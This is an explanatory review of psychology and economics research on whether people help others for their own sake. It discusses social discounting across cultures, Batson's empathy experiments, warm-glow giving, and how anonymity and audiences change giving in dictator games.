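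Even the general finding may not hold everywhere. In *Generalizability is not optional*, Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) found that 40 of the 43 participant groups they reviewed from comparable studies consisted of Americans, university students or both. They then adapted the task for 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 people in a rural settlement in West Sumatra, Indonesia, and gave it to 40 American students for comparison.

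Participants ranked the 20 people they felt closest to outside their own household. They then made choices affecting the 1st, 2nd, 5th, 10th and 20th people on their list, for real stakes worth between half a day's and a full day's wage. The Bangladeshi villagers chose between amounts of rice, because gifts of money might have harmed relationships in the village. Everyone chose in private, and recipients did not learn who their gifts came from.

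As expected, the American students' generosity, adjusted for the recipient's need and genetic relatedness, fell between the 1st and the 20th person. The drop was about 0.3 on the researchers' index, from a starting point of about 0.7 for a needier non-relative. In Bangladesh the index did not fall, and in Indonesia it fell by only about 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In all three places, people gave more to those they considered needier than themselves than to those they considered less needy.

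Most of the Bangladeshi villagers (160 of 200) gave nothing to anyone, which could have hidden an effect of distance. However, Tiokhin and colleagues got the same result when they analysed only people who gave something, and the Indonesians gave much more without favouring closer people. Participants' explanations also fit the data. Most people at every site mentioned need, but a majority mentioned relationships only in the United States. People in the Bangladeshi villages may see a gift to someone who doesn't need it as a claim to superiority. People in the Indonesian settlement expect anyone with a windfall to share it.

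These villagers may still favour those close to them. The list left out members of their own households, where we would expect the strongest favouritism, and an earlier study in the same part of Bangladesh found that social closeness strongly predicted how much people reported helping each other. It seems likely that the task measures a kind of giving that follows personal feelings in some places and local rules about need in others.

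Two other comparisons suggest that the differences are not simply between rich and poor countries. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* found an effect of social distance among the Turkana of Kenya, in Hunan, China, and in St. Louis in the United States. In *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, Chinese students gave more to close family than French students did, but the two groups were about equally generous to everyone else.

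### People who discount less, and people who discount more

A study led by Kruti Vekaria in Abigail Marsh's research group found that generosity falls much less with social distance among people who have given a kidney to a stranger than among other people. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* reports that several kinds of unusually altruistic people place a higher value on the welfare of distant others.

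A lower k makes little difference near the top of the list and a large one near the bottom. If V is $75 and k falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the amount given up for the closest person rises only from $71 to $74, while the amount for the 100th rises from $12.50 to $37.50. Someone with a low k might therefore treat her best friend much as anyone else would and stand out only in what she does for strangers. But researchers studied these people after their altruistic acts, and giving a kidney to a stranger could itself change how someone feels about strangers or about herself.

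By contrast, work published in 2025 reported that people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, part of a brain structure involved in emotion and learning, discounted more steeply than people without the damage. This suggests that the region helps people value those who are not close to them. Damage confined to this area is very rare, so such research relies on very few people.

### Favouring one's own group

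People also favour members of their own group, including strangers, even when the group is based on something trivial. Experimenters sometimes group participants by whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and still find favouritism.

*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) describes two main explanations for why people favour their own group. Henri Tajfel and other social psychologists argued that favouritism is a preference: people make their groups part of their own identity and so come to care more about fellow members. Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues argued instead that people expect members of their own group to return help, directly or through others, and want to keep a good reputation among them. This theory, called bounded generalized reciprocity, predicts that favouritism should disappear when the recipient doesn't know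 that the giver belongs to the same group.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player may cooperate with a fellow group member because she cares about him or because she expects him to cooperate too, and her choice doesn't show which. A dictator game removes the second reason. Other games help to separate loyalty from hostility. In one, players can contribute to a pool that benefits their own group without affecting the other group, or to a pool that benefits their own group equally and also takes money from the other group. Someone who wants only to help her own group has no reason to use the second pool.

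A meta-analysis of such experiments by Daniel Balliet and colleagues found that people cooperate somewhat more with their own group. The difference was larger when players' outcomes depended on each other's choices, as bounded generalized reciprocity predicts. A smaller difference remained in dictator games, and expected repayment cannot easily explain it. Angelo Romano and colleagues later found that people favoured compatriots over foreigners to a similar degree across 42 nations, whether their choices were public or private. However, the study used a prisoner's dilemma, so participants may have favoured compatriots because they expected more cooperation from them, even when choices were private.

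Everett, Faber and Crockett tested the effect of privacy in a separate experiment, reported in *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* (2015). Students started with £18 and could pay £1 or £3 to improve another person's odds in a lottery. This person belonged either to their own group or to another, and the groups were supposedly based on taste in art. In the public condition, the recipient might learn the student's choice and group. In the private condition, the recipient would never learn that the student had been given a choice.

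Students helped their own group more than the other group, and they helped both groups more in public than in private. Favouritism was not noticeably weaker in private, although it should have been if students favoured their group mainly to impress it. But the analysis included only about 30 students in each of two versions of the experiment, too few to rule out a modest effect of privacy. Everett and colleagues suggest that students were following a habit of helping their own group, whatever the incentives. People might still acquire such a habit because it usually earns them a good reputation.

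In *Influence of Self-Relevance and Reputational Concerns on Altruistic Moral Decision Making*, Zhan, Xiao and colleagues (2019) asked Chinese participants to imagine dilemmas such as being on the way to an important meeting and coming across someone who has suddenly fallen ill. Participants said they would help a friend in 81% of cases, an acquaintance in 68% and a stranger in 56%. In a second study, the gap narrowed when participants thought the person needing help would probably see their answer. A wish to look good therefore seems to have made people less partial, although they only had to imagine helping. The gap may also have narrowed because the rate for friends was already high and had less room to rise.

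### How people judge those who neglect their families

Friends and relatives may not want impartial treatment. In *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020), participants judged characters who helped either a stranger or a relative. When the character didn't have to choose between the two, participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger, perhaps because they saw helping a relative as only a duty. But when the character did have to choose, they thought worse of someone who helped the stranger than of someone who helped the relative. This judgement reversed if the character held a role that required impartiality.

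Jim Everett and co-workers found a similar distinction in *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018). Participants preferred a friend or spouse who felt special obligations to those close to them over one who gave everybody's welfare equal weight, but had no such preference when choosing a political leader. If people want friends who will put them first, a reputation for loyalty may be worth more than a reputation for kindness to everyone. Under the theory of partner choice in the previous section, competition for partners could then have favoured partiality.

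### Is partiality evidence against altruism?

People can be psychologically altruistic without caring about everyone equally. A father who would give a kidney to his daughter but not to a stranger may want her health as an end in itself. His partiality shows whom he cares about and how much. It would be evidence against altruism if it depended on what he expected to get back, so that he lost interest in his daughter once she could do nothing for him.

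Some partiality probably does come from expecting something in return, which would help explain the food gifts among the Ache and the greater in-group favouritism in games where players depend on each other. It is harder to explain in this way why people favour their own group even in dictator games, or why Tiokhin's participants gave more to needier people, who would seem less able to repay them and would not learn where the gift came from. We would expect this giving if people cared about the recipients' welfare, though local norms about need might also explain it.

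Partiality does count against the stronger claim that people care about everyone's welfare almost equally. With the illustrative values used above, someone would give up nearly six times as much for the closest person on her list as for the 100th. So we learn little about whether she cares about a stranger from evidence that she loves her brother or would suffer for him.

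## Does empathy make people want another's welfare for its own sake?

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson has spent four decades testing whether people ever care about a stranger's welfare as an end in itself. He separates two reactions to someone else's suffering. Empathic concern is a feeling for the other person, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness, while personal distress is feeling upset or anxious oneself. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he restates his "empathy-altruism hypothesis", which holds that empathic concern makes people want to relieve the other person's need as an end in itself.

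People who feel more empathic concern tend to help more, as Nancy Eisenberg and Paul Miller found in 1987 when they combined the results of many studies that measured empathy in different ways. But this finding does not rule out selfish motives. Sympathy may be unpleasant, so that people help to stop feeling it, or it may arise in situations where people help to avoid blame or guilt. Batson's method is to list the selfish goals that helping could serve and then, for each one, create a situation in which people can reach the goal more easily without helping. If people who feel empathic concern still help, they were probably not pursuing that goal.

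### Watching Elaine

In the best-known experiment, from 1981, students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was an actor and the video was a recording. She appeared to find the shocks very uncomfortable, and after the second trial she said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them. The experimenter then asked each student watching whether they would take her place.

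Batson's team varied empathy by showing students a questionnaire about values and interests, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with answers either very similar to the student's own or very different. They varied the ease of escape by telling some students that they could leave if they declined to help, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. A student who only wants to stop feeling bad should leave if she can, and help if refusing means watching more shocks. Both hypotheses predict this for students with little empathy. Their predictions differ for students who feel a lot of empathy and are free to leave. These students should leave if they want relief for themselves, but help if they want relief for Elaine.

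Most of them offered to take her place, while students with little empathy mostly left when they could. Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments, some with a different person in need and a different way of making escape easy. But when they told students that the shocks would be the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who felt empathy behaved as the egoistic account predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as compatible with altruism, because a sincere desire to help can be weaker than a desire to avoid severe pain. That is reasonable, but it means only the experiments with a moderate sacrifice really test the hypothesis.

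But leaving the room may not end the discomfort. Someone who abandoned her mother in distress would expect to go on thinking about her, and students who felt strong empathy for Elaine may have expected the same. They would then have had a selfish reason to help whether or not they could leave. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could stop thinking about the sufferer. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants believed this would be easy. So in situations like this, people who feel empathy don't seem to help mainly to relieve their own distress, which was the reason Hobbes gave for his alms.

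### Avoiding blame and guilt

In 1986, Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested whether empathy leads people to help because they fear blame. Students read notes from "Janet", a lonely first-year student. Some tried to imagine how she felt, while others focused on her writing technique and tried to stay objective. They then received an unexpected invitation to spend time with her as part of a study of relationships. In one condition, the experimenter would know how they had responded, and Janet would find out if they refused. In the other, students replied in a sealed envelope, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Students with more empathy offered more help in both conditions.

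The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sealed envelope would not hide anything from God, so students who expected divine punishment for ignoring Janet had the same reason to help in both conditions. Nobody has tested this explanation systematically, though an obvious check would be to compare believers with atheists. The explanation is worth taking seriously because, according to the encyclopedia, Batson and his colleagues found that two common religious orientations among Christians went with more helping, but that the underlying motive appeared to be egoistic.

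People may also help to avoid guilt, which they can feel even when nobody else knows they refused. In experiments published in 1988, Batson's team gave some participants a good excuse for refusing, such as being told that most earlier participants had refused, which should have made it easier to refuse without guilt. Participants with little empathy helped less when they had an excuse, but those with more empathy helped about as readily with an excuse as without one.

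The same team also tried to find out what participants were thinking about while they decided. Participants named the ink colours of printed words, a task that usually takes longer when a word's meaning is already on one's mind. Some words related to guilt and shame, some to praise, and others to the needs of the person they could help. Among participants who felt empathy, those who responded more slowly to the words about her needs tended to help more, while slower responses to the other words were not linked to more helping. This evidence is indirect, since people may think about a victim's needs out of guilt.

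### Cheering oneself up

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed that empathy makes people sad, and that people help to feel better. In 1987 they gave participants a harmless pill and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so nothing they did could improve it. Participants who believed this gave less help, even if they felt empathy for the person in need.

Later experiments mostly found the opposite. When David Schroeder and colleagues used a similar procedure, participants who felt empathy were still fairly willing to help after hearing that their mood could not change. Batson's team told some participants that they would soon watch a film that would cheer them up whether or not they helped. Among participants who felt empathy, those expecting the film helped just as much as those who expected no film.

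In 1990, John Dovidio and colleagues asked participants to take the perspective of a young woman who had two different problems, and directed their attention to one of them. Empathy made participants more likely to help, but only with the problem that had aroused it. If they had only wanted to cheer themselves up by doing a good deed, they should have been as willing to help with the other problem.

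### Merging self and other

Cialdini has also argued that empathy comes with a feeling of oneness, so that a person who helps someone else is in a sense helping herself. Melvin Lerner put the idea more harshly, arguing that people are filled with kindness for "our own sweet, innocent selves" because they imagine themselves in the victim's position.

Cialdini and colleagues (1997) measured oneness by showing participants seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and asking which pair best represented their relationship with the person in need. They also asked how far participants would use the word "we" for the relationship. In three studies, these answers predicted willingness to help, and empathy did not improve the prediction. Batson and colleagues replied that the studies had methodological problems. In two experiments designed to avoid these problems, empathy did contribute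 to helping.

Even if Cialdini were right about the statistics, his measures would not show that people are helping themselves. A woman of 30 who saves for her own old age is self-interested because she and the pensioner she will become are the same person. Someone who chooses two heavily overlapping circles to describe a friendship doesn't think she and her friend are the same person. As Joshua May notes, anyone who really believed she existed in two bodies would probably be delusional. Cialdini's studies are a more serious challenge to the claim that empathy, rather than a sense of closeness, makes people help. But people who help because they feel close to someone may still want that person's good for its own sake.

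### Larger and more anonymous tests

Most of these experiments had few participants, and many psychological findings from small samples have failed to replicate. William McAuliffe and colleagues therefore ran a larger online study in 2018, with 680 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the results were "unambiguously supportive" of the link between empathy and helping. Online participants have less reason to worry about what an experimenter thinks of them, although they could still be helping to avoid guilt.

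McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the Janet experiment with about 280 participants, who could volunteer for up to ten hours. Participants who imagined the writer's feelings did not volunteer reliably more hours than those who tried to stay objective, but participants who reported more empathic concern did volunteer more. In the private condition, each additional point on the concern scale went with about 36% more hours. This relationship was somewhat weaker in public, though not reliably so. If empathy made people afraid of blame, we would expect it to be stronger in public.

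The instructions may have been too weak to affect behaviour much, since they raised empathic concern by only about a third of a point on average. If empathic concern causes helping at the rate found in private, we would expect the instructions to add only about 12% to the hours volunteered, and McCauley and colleagues could easily have missed an effect several times that size. But because they found no effect of the instructions, their evidence is only a correlation. People who report a lot of sympathy may be more helpful for other reasons, or may report sympathy because they have already decided to help.

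McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, offer an explanation for the weak effect. They pooled experiments of this kind and found that instructions to stay objective reduced empathic concern, but instructions to imagine another person's feelings did not reliably raise it above the level felt without instructions. Many people apparently feel concern for someone in need without prompting, so the "low-empathy" participants in these experiments may have been holding back a normal reaction.

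Feelings other than empathy can also make people more helpful. In *Empathy leads to increased online charitable behaviour when time is the currency*, Farrelly and Bennett used a website on which participants could spend time earning donations of rice for charity. Participants spent more time on it after the researchers made them feel either empathy or anger. Some of the help usually credited to empathy may therefore come from emotional arousal in general. General arousal would not explain Dovidio's finding that people helped only with the problem that had aroused their empathy.

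### Warm glow

Batson's participants helped a particular person whose story they had just heard. Economists have studied gifts to charity more generally, and many of them suspect that donors enjoy giving. James Andreoni called this enjoyment "warm glow", meaning the satisfaction people get from the act of giving itself, apart from what the gift achieves. In his model, a donor's satisfaction depends on three quantities:

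U = U(x, G, g)

A "pure altruist" cares about what she keeps for herself and the total that the cause receives from everyone. Someone moved only by warm glow cares about what she keeps and the size of her own gift. Andreoni argued that many donors are "impure altruists" who care about all three.

A tax can distinguish donors who care only about what the recipient gets from donors who also enjoy giving. Suppose Maria would give $30 to a family whose house has burned down, but the government first taxes her $10 and gives it to the family. If she cares only about what the family receives, she will reduce her gift to $20, so the family still gets $30 of her money. Economists call this complete crowding out. If she also enjoys giving, she will reduce her gift by less than $10, because a smaller gift brings her less satisfaction.

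How much less depends on what the family already has. When it has almost nothing, Maria's concern for the family is a strong reason to give. Once other people have provided for it, this concern matters less, but she can still enjoy giving. Crowding out should therefore be smaller for an impure altruist when others give more, while for a pure altruist it should be complete however much others give, as long as she is still giving something.

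Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie tested this prediction in 2017. Each participant could give money to help a child whose home had been damaged by fire. A foundation also gave a fixed amount, and nobody else could give to the same child. Crowding out was weaker when the foundation gave more, so participants were not pure altruists. But the warm glow was weak, and concern for what the child received explained most of the giving.

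This result counts against the idea that people give mainly to feel pleased with themselves. It fits an earlier finding by Batson's team, who told participants that a woman they expected to receive shocks was now safe. Participants who felt empathy for her were in a better mood afterwards, whether or not they had helped her. But economists' "pure altruism" differs from psychological altruism. Someone who gives only because the thought of the child upsets her will also give less when a foundation helps the child, so this test cannot replace Batson's experiments on escape.

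William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart looked for both of Andreoni's motives in the brain. In a 2007 study, they scanned participants while money moved from their accounts to a food bank. Some transfers were voluntary, and others were compulsory, like a tax. Brain areas that respond to rewards became more active even when the transfer was compulsory and participants could take no credit for it. Activity was higher still when the transfer was voluntary, as we would expect if people also feel a warm glow. Participants whose brains responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own also tended to give more when they had a choice.

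These scans give little support to hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. People are usually pleased when they get what they want, whatever it is. If Maria wants the family to be safe, she will be pleased to hear that it is, but this doesn't show that she wanted the pleasure. Reward areas also respond to many things, so their activity is weak evidence about exactly what a participant found rewarding.

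### Would natural selection favour direct concern?

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson thought experiments like Batson's could not rule out hedonism, so they turned to evolution instead. In *Unto Others* (1998), they compared different ways a mind could produce parental care. A hedonistic mother feels distressed when she sees her child in danger, and decides to help because she believes it will end her distress. A mother who wants her child's welfare for its own sake sees the danger and wants to help, without needing any belief about her own feelings.

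Sober and Wilson argued that the direct route is more reliable, because the hedonistic mother might not feel distressed enough, or might find an easier way to feel better. Suppose each step after noticing the danger works 90% of the time. If the direct route has one step and the hedonistic route has two, they work 90% and 81% of the time. A mother with both motives helps unless both routes fail, which happens about 2% of the time if the failures are independent (0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019). Sober and Wilson thought selection would probably favour this mixture of motives. A mother who has it is a psychological altruist, even though she also wants to avoid distress.

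In 2007 the philosopher Stephen Stich objected that this argument oversimplifies the mind. It assumes that the hedonistic mother could lose, or never form, the belief that helping will make her feel better. But natural selection could have built this belief in so firmly that hardly any experience would dislodge it. If her distress were equally dependable, she would protect her child almost as reliably as an altruistic mother would. In 2011 Armin Schulz argued that Stich's objections did not defeat Sober and Wilson's case.

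This dispute probably cannot be settled without knowing how easily evolution could have produced each kind of mind. The argument is also about parents and children, so even if it succeeded, it would not show that people have an ultimate concern for strangers like Elaine. Stich, Doris and Roedder, in *Altruism* (2010), conclude that neither egoists nor altruists have made a convincing case from evolution, but they are considerably more optimistic about the experiments in social psychology.

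### Unselfish motives other than altruism

Some of Batson's participants may have helped out of duty, like the finder who returns a wallet because the money is not hers. Batson and Shaw themselves argue for a "pluralism" of motives behind helping in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991). Besides egoism and altruism, Batson recognises collectivism, where the ultimate goal is a group's good, and principlism, where it is to uphold a moral principle such as fairness. In 2011 he wrote that there was no clear evidence for or against principlism as an ultimate goal.

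McCauley and colleagues' repeat of the Janet experiment provides a little evidence about whether people help out of moral principle. Before or after deciding how many hours to volunteer, participants said how far they accepted the principle of caring for people in need. Each additional point of agreement went with about 2.6 times as many hours volunteered in private, but only about 10% more in public. One interpretation is that people who hold this principle follow it even when nobody is watching, and an audience gives others a reason to do the same. But people who endorse the principle may simply be more compassionate.

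The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a norm psychology could give people an ultimate desire to follow any of their society's customs, not only its moral principles. Helping could also be a habit strengthened by past rewards, or an automatic response favoured by natural selection, with no ultimate desire behind it. Batson did not design his experiments to rule out these possibilities, and the encyclopedia concludes that he has made great progress but has not proved that altruism exists.

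These alternatives explain some of the results better than others. A custom of helping people in need could lead participants to help Elaine even when they were free to leave, or Janet even when nobody would know. It is less clear why the custom would make people more likely to help Elaine when she shares their interests, or why it would lead them to help a woman with only the one of her two problems they had been thinking about. Habit is a poor explanation for students offering to take a stranger's electric shocks, since few can have done so before.

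An egoist can also combine explanations, since most of the experiments remove only one selfish goal at a time. Perhaps students helped Elaine to avoid guilt, and people who had a good excuse not to help did so anyway to relieve their own distress. But the selfish goal would then have to change from one experiment to the next, always to one that the experimenters had left in place. It seems more likely that people who feel empathic concern often want the other person's suffering to end, and not only as a means to something for themselves. The experiments don't show how much everyday help comes from this desire, because the experimenters chose people and stories likely to arouse sympathy.

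## How much do people give when no one can know, and how much more when watched?

Unlike the people in need in Batson's experiments, the recipient in a dictator game usually needs the money no more than the giver does, so there is little to sympathise with. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of 131 papers and found that players still gave away about 28% of the money on average, though 36% gave nothing.

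Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) pointed out in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* that in every "anonymous" bargaining experiment they knew of, the experimenter knew who the giver was, even though the recipient did not. A student may worry that if she keeps all the money, the experimenter will think her greedy or won't invite her to other paid experiments. Any gift she makes could therefore come from concern for the recipient, for the experimenter's opinion or for her own self-image.

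### Hiding the gift from the experimenter

Hoffman and colleagues devised a "double-blind" game, in which neither the recipient nor the experimenter can find out who gave what. Fifteen people were in one room and fourteen in another. One of the fifteen served as a monitor, and the rest went one at a time to the back of the room with an unmarked envelope. Twelve of the envelopes contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two contained only slips. Behind a large cardboard box, each person pocketed any ten pieces of paper and sealed the other ten in the envelope, so every envelope came back equally thick. The monitor then handed out the envelopes in the other room. A recipient who found only blank slips could not tell whether the giver had kept the money or never had any.

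Over three sessions, 36 people each opened an envelope of money and chose how much to leave for a recipient. Two thirds left nothing, and 84% left at most $1. Only four left $3 or more, including two who left half and one who left $9. These figures imply an average gift of roughly 90 cents, with more than a quarter of the total coming from the person who left $9. *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, 1999) reports that in later double-blind games, more than 60% of players kept everything and nobody gave half.

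Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in such games may be due to "a social concern for what others may think". But their double-blind game may also have reduced giving in another way. Participants had to open an envelope inside a cardboard box, and they may have taken this precaution as a sign that the experimenters expected them to keep the money. Giving also fell sharply in a version that hid nothing from the experimenter, but in which participants earned the role of dictator by doing well in a quiz and the instructions described the division of the money as a sale. Only 4% gave $4 and nobody gave $5, and the difference between this version and the double-blind one was not statistically reliable. Feeling entitled to the money may reduce giving almost as much as privacy does.

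Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, therefore tried to change only whether the experimenter could identify the participants. They made the same change in three commonly used games and found no significant effect on generosity in any of them. This suggests that some of the fall in Hoffman's experiment had causes other than anonymity from the experimenter, though it doesn't prove that the experimenter's opinion is irrelevant.

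In a double-blind game, giving can't improve anyone's reputation with the experimenter or anyone else. People may still give because they care about the recipient or want to think well of themselves. Some may also want to help the experimenters get the result they seem to be looking for, even anonymously. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) mentions that the participants were all undergraduates at the same university, which may have made them kinder to each other than to strangers.

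### The option to take money

In the usual dictator game, keeping everything is the most selfish choice a dictator can make. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, changed this by letting some dictators take money from the recipient. Both players started with $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the basic version, the dictator could give the recipient any part of the extra $5. In two other versions, the dictator could also take money from the recipient, either $1 or up to $5. In a final version, both players first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting and handling mail for a charity.

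| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average change for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | +$1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | +$0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The fall from 71% to 35% in the share of people who gave anything is the hardest result to reconcile with simple concern for the recipient. A dictator who gives $1 in the basic version apparently prefers the recipient to have $6 rather than $5. If she cares only about how much each of them ends up with, adding the option to leave the recipient with $4 should not change that preference.

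One explanation is that many dictators give to avoid being, or looking, as selfish as the rules allow. When they can take money, giving nothing no longer looks so bad. Another is that people treat the options as a clue to how they should behave. In the usual game, as List describes it, a person in authority hands a student some money and asks whether she wants to share it. If the person in authority says she may also take the other student's money, she may conclude she is entitled to all of it. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that the option to take could reverse people's generosity. He suggested that giving may be an artefact of the experiment, or that people judge an option by comparing it with the alternatives.

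In 2014, Zhang and Ortmann checked how Engel had classified the experiments in his meta-analysis and found that a taking option substantially reduces giving. Engel had found no significant effect, which had raised some doubt about how general the effect was.

Most people in List's experiment would not take money that the recipient had earned. Of the 47 dictators in the final version, only 13 took anything, and about two thirds neither took nor gave. Those who took nothing may have thought it wrong to take someone's wages, which they could believe without feeling any sympathy for the person who earned them. But List modelled his procedures on the standard game, so they may also have cared what the experimenter would think.

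People also give much less when they have earned the money. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) noted that people still shared in about 40% of cases in an earlier fully anonymous game. They then combined anonymity with earned money and higher stakes, and 97% of dictators kept everything, according to *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017).

### Leaving quietly

In an experiment that Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes published in 2006, dictators first decided how much to give. The experimenters then offered them slightly less than the full sum to leave without playing. If a dictator left, the recipient would get nothing, but would never learn that there had been a game.

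Suppose the game is for $20 and leaving pays $18. If the dictator cares only about money, she should stay and keep $20. If she also cares about the recipient, she can stay, give away $2 and still have $18. Neither motive gives her a reason to leave, but a substantial minority of dictators did. Hardly anyone left when the recipient would not learn about the game even if the dictator stayed.

People who leave are apparently paying to avoid disappointing someone who knows what they could have done. They have no reputation to gain, because the recipient doesn't know who they are. The design doesn't show whether they dislike being resented by a stranger or feel sorry for a stranger whose hopes they have raised, but it does show that some people who give in the usual game would rather not have had the choice.

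### Choosing not to know

People can also protect themselves by not finding out how their choices affect others. In an experiment Dana published with Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang in 2007, dictators chose between two options, one of which paid them a little more. When they could see that this option was much worse for the other player, most gave up the extra money. Other dictators knew only their own payments. The option that paid them more might be bad for the other player or good for both, and they could find out for free by clicking a button. Many didn't click, and the fair choice was less common in this group.

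Some people who don't click presumably have no use for the information because they would be selfish with or without the button, so they can't explain why fair choices became less common. Others must behave fairly when the facts are in front of them and selfishly when they can avoid the facts. A few of these may not bother to click, but the rest seem to want to avoid knowingly hurting someone, which is different from wanting the other person to do well. A passer-by who leaves a wallet on the pavement without checking it for an address may be doing much the same.

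In *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money*, Arfer, Bixter and Luhmann (2015) point out that it is unclear whether the players in this experiment could identify each other, so their reputations may not have been at stake. This makes self-image a more likely motive than a wish to impress the other player. A meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues (2023) confirmed the main findings across many similar experiments. A large minority of people avoided the information, and people were less altruistic when they could avoid it than when they had it from the start. Vu and colleagues consider the results consistent with people looking for an excuse that lets them keep a good opinion of themselves.

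Wilful ignorance makes it harder to use double-blind giving as a measure of altruism. Sealed envelopes hide a person's choice from everyone else, but she still knows what she did and how it affected the recipient. If she would have kept the money when she could avoid knowing that effect, her gift depended on her self-image and not only on concern for the recipient.

### Giving outside an experiment

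Everyone in these studies knew they were taking part in an experiment. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) avoided this problem by running a dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas. A man working with the researchers gave someone waiting there some casino chips, saying he was in a hurry and had no time to cash them. A second man, also working with the researchers, stood nearby. In one version, the first man only handed over the chips. In another, he also mentioned that the person could share them with the second man. In a third, people knew it was an experiment.

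*Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* reports that none of the 60 people in the first two versions of its experiment, who did not know about the experiment, gave away any chips, whereas people who did know shared some. If the method is sound, the paper argues, people give in dictator games only because they know they are in an experiment. It also cautions against concluding too much from one study in one population.

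The choice at the bus stop was hardly private, since the other man was standing there. Being watched by a stranger apparently did not make people generous when they had no reason to think he expected anything. This suggests that an audience matters mainly when people believe it will judge them for not giving.

The study is good evidence that experiments prompt people to share, but weaker evidence that people don't care about strangers. Giving half of a windfall to a man at a bus stop is odd, and he had no obvious need for it. Although none of the 60 people gave anything, the true rate of giving could still be around 5%. People also help strangers in many other ways outside the laboratory, such as returning lost wallets.

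### Adding an audience

The cleanest way to study reputation is to change only whether it will matter later. Milinski describes an experiment by Dirk Semmann and colleagues in which groups of six alternated between a public goods game and an indirect reciprocity game like the one he ran with Swiss students. Each player had two pseudonyms. One appeared in both games, so a player who contributed little under it could expect less help later. The other appeared only in some rounds of the public goods game, so it could not affect her reputation in the other game. Players cooperated much more under the name used in both games. The experimenters could see every choice under both names, so concern for their opinion can't explain the difference. Players cooperated more because they expected a good reputation to earn them money.

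Real audiences usually affect people in several ways at once. Arfer and colleagues describe a study by Tamas Bereczkei and co-workers in which students could volunteer for charities. A quarter volunteered when their classmates could not see their decision, and half did when their classmates could see it. The students would go on meeting each other, so a good reputation might have been useful to them, but some may have wanted only to avoid an awkward moment.

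Erez Yoeli and colleagues (2013) put sign-up sheets in shared areas of residential buildings in California. Residents could join a programme that helped to prevent power cuts by reducing their use of air conditioning when demand was high. They signed up with their name and flat number on some sheets, and with a code that meant nothing to their neighbours on others. More people joined when they had to give their names, and the effect was larger where neighbours were more likely to have lasting relationships, such as among owners rather than renters. We would expect this if people care about their reputation with those they will meet again. The experiment doesn't show whether residents hoped for admiration or feared that a missing name would make them look selfish.

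Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) studied this kind of pressure with door-to-door fundraisers. Some households got a flyer on their door saying when a fundraiser would come. People who wanted to give could then arrange to be home, while those who gave only because they found it hard to refuse could go out or ignore the bell. Households that got a flyer were less likely to open the door. When the flyer also had a box to tick to prevent the visit, fewer people gave, and most of the lost gifts were small.

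People avoided the fundraisers much as the dictators paid to leave. Many people seem to give small amounts to end an uncomfortable conversation. Larger gifts held up better, which is what we would expect if those donors cared about the cause. But donors who enjoy the warm glow of giving would also have no reason to avoid the fundraiser.

*Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* describes a dictator game played in a shopping mall by people who had agreed to be filmed and shown on the internet. Players gave a lot compared with those in other experiments, and some gave everything away, but a considerable number kept all the money despite the publicity. People who agree to appear on the internet may be unusual, so we can't infer much about how publicity would affect others.

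*No good deed goes unpunished* cites a meta-analysis by Alex Bradley and colleagues (2018), who found that people are on average slightly more prosocial when others can observe them, but that the effect differs greatly between situations. The average combines experiments where a good reputation is worth money with experiments where it is worth nothing, so we can learn little from it about either kind. Semmann's players had a clear reason to want a good record, whereas many people in other experiments would never meet their audience again.

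### Pictures of eyes

For some years, it seemed that even a slight hint of being watched might make people give more. In 2005, Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported that people gave more in a dictator game when the computer screen displayed a stylised pair of eyes. The following year, Melissa Bateson and colleagues described an experiment in a university common room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. People paid more in weeks when the researchers put up a picture of eyes than in weeks when they put up a picture of flowers.

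These findings attracted a lot of attention because people could hardly have been calculating how a picture would affect their reputation. They seemed to be responding to signs of being watched, such as a poster of staring eyes.

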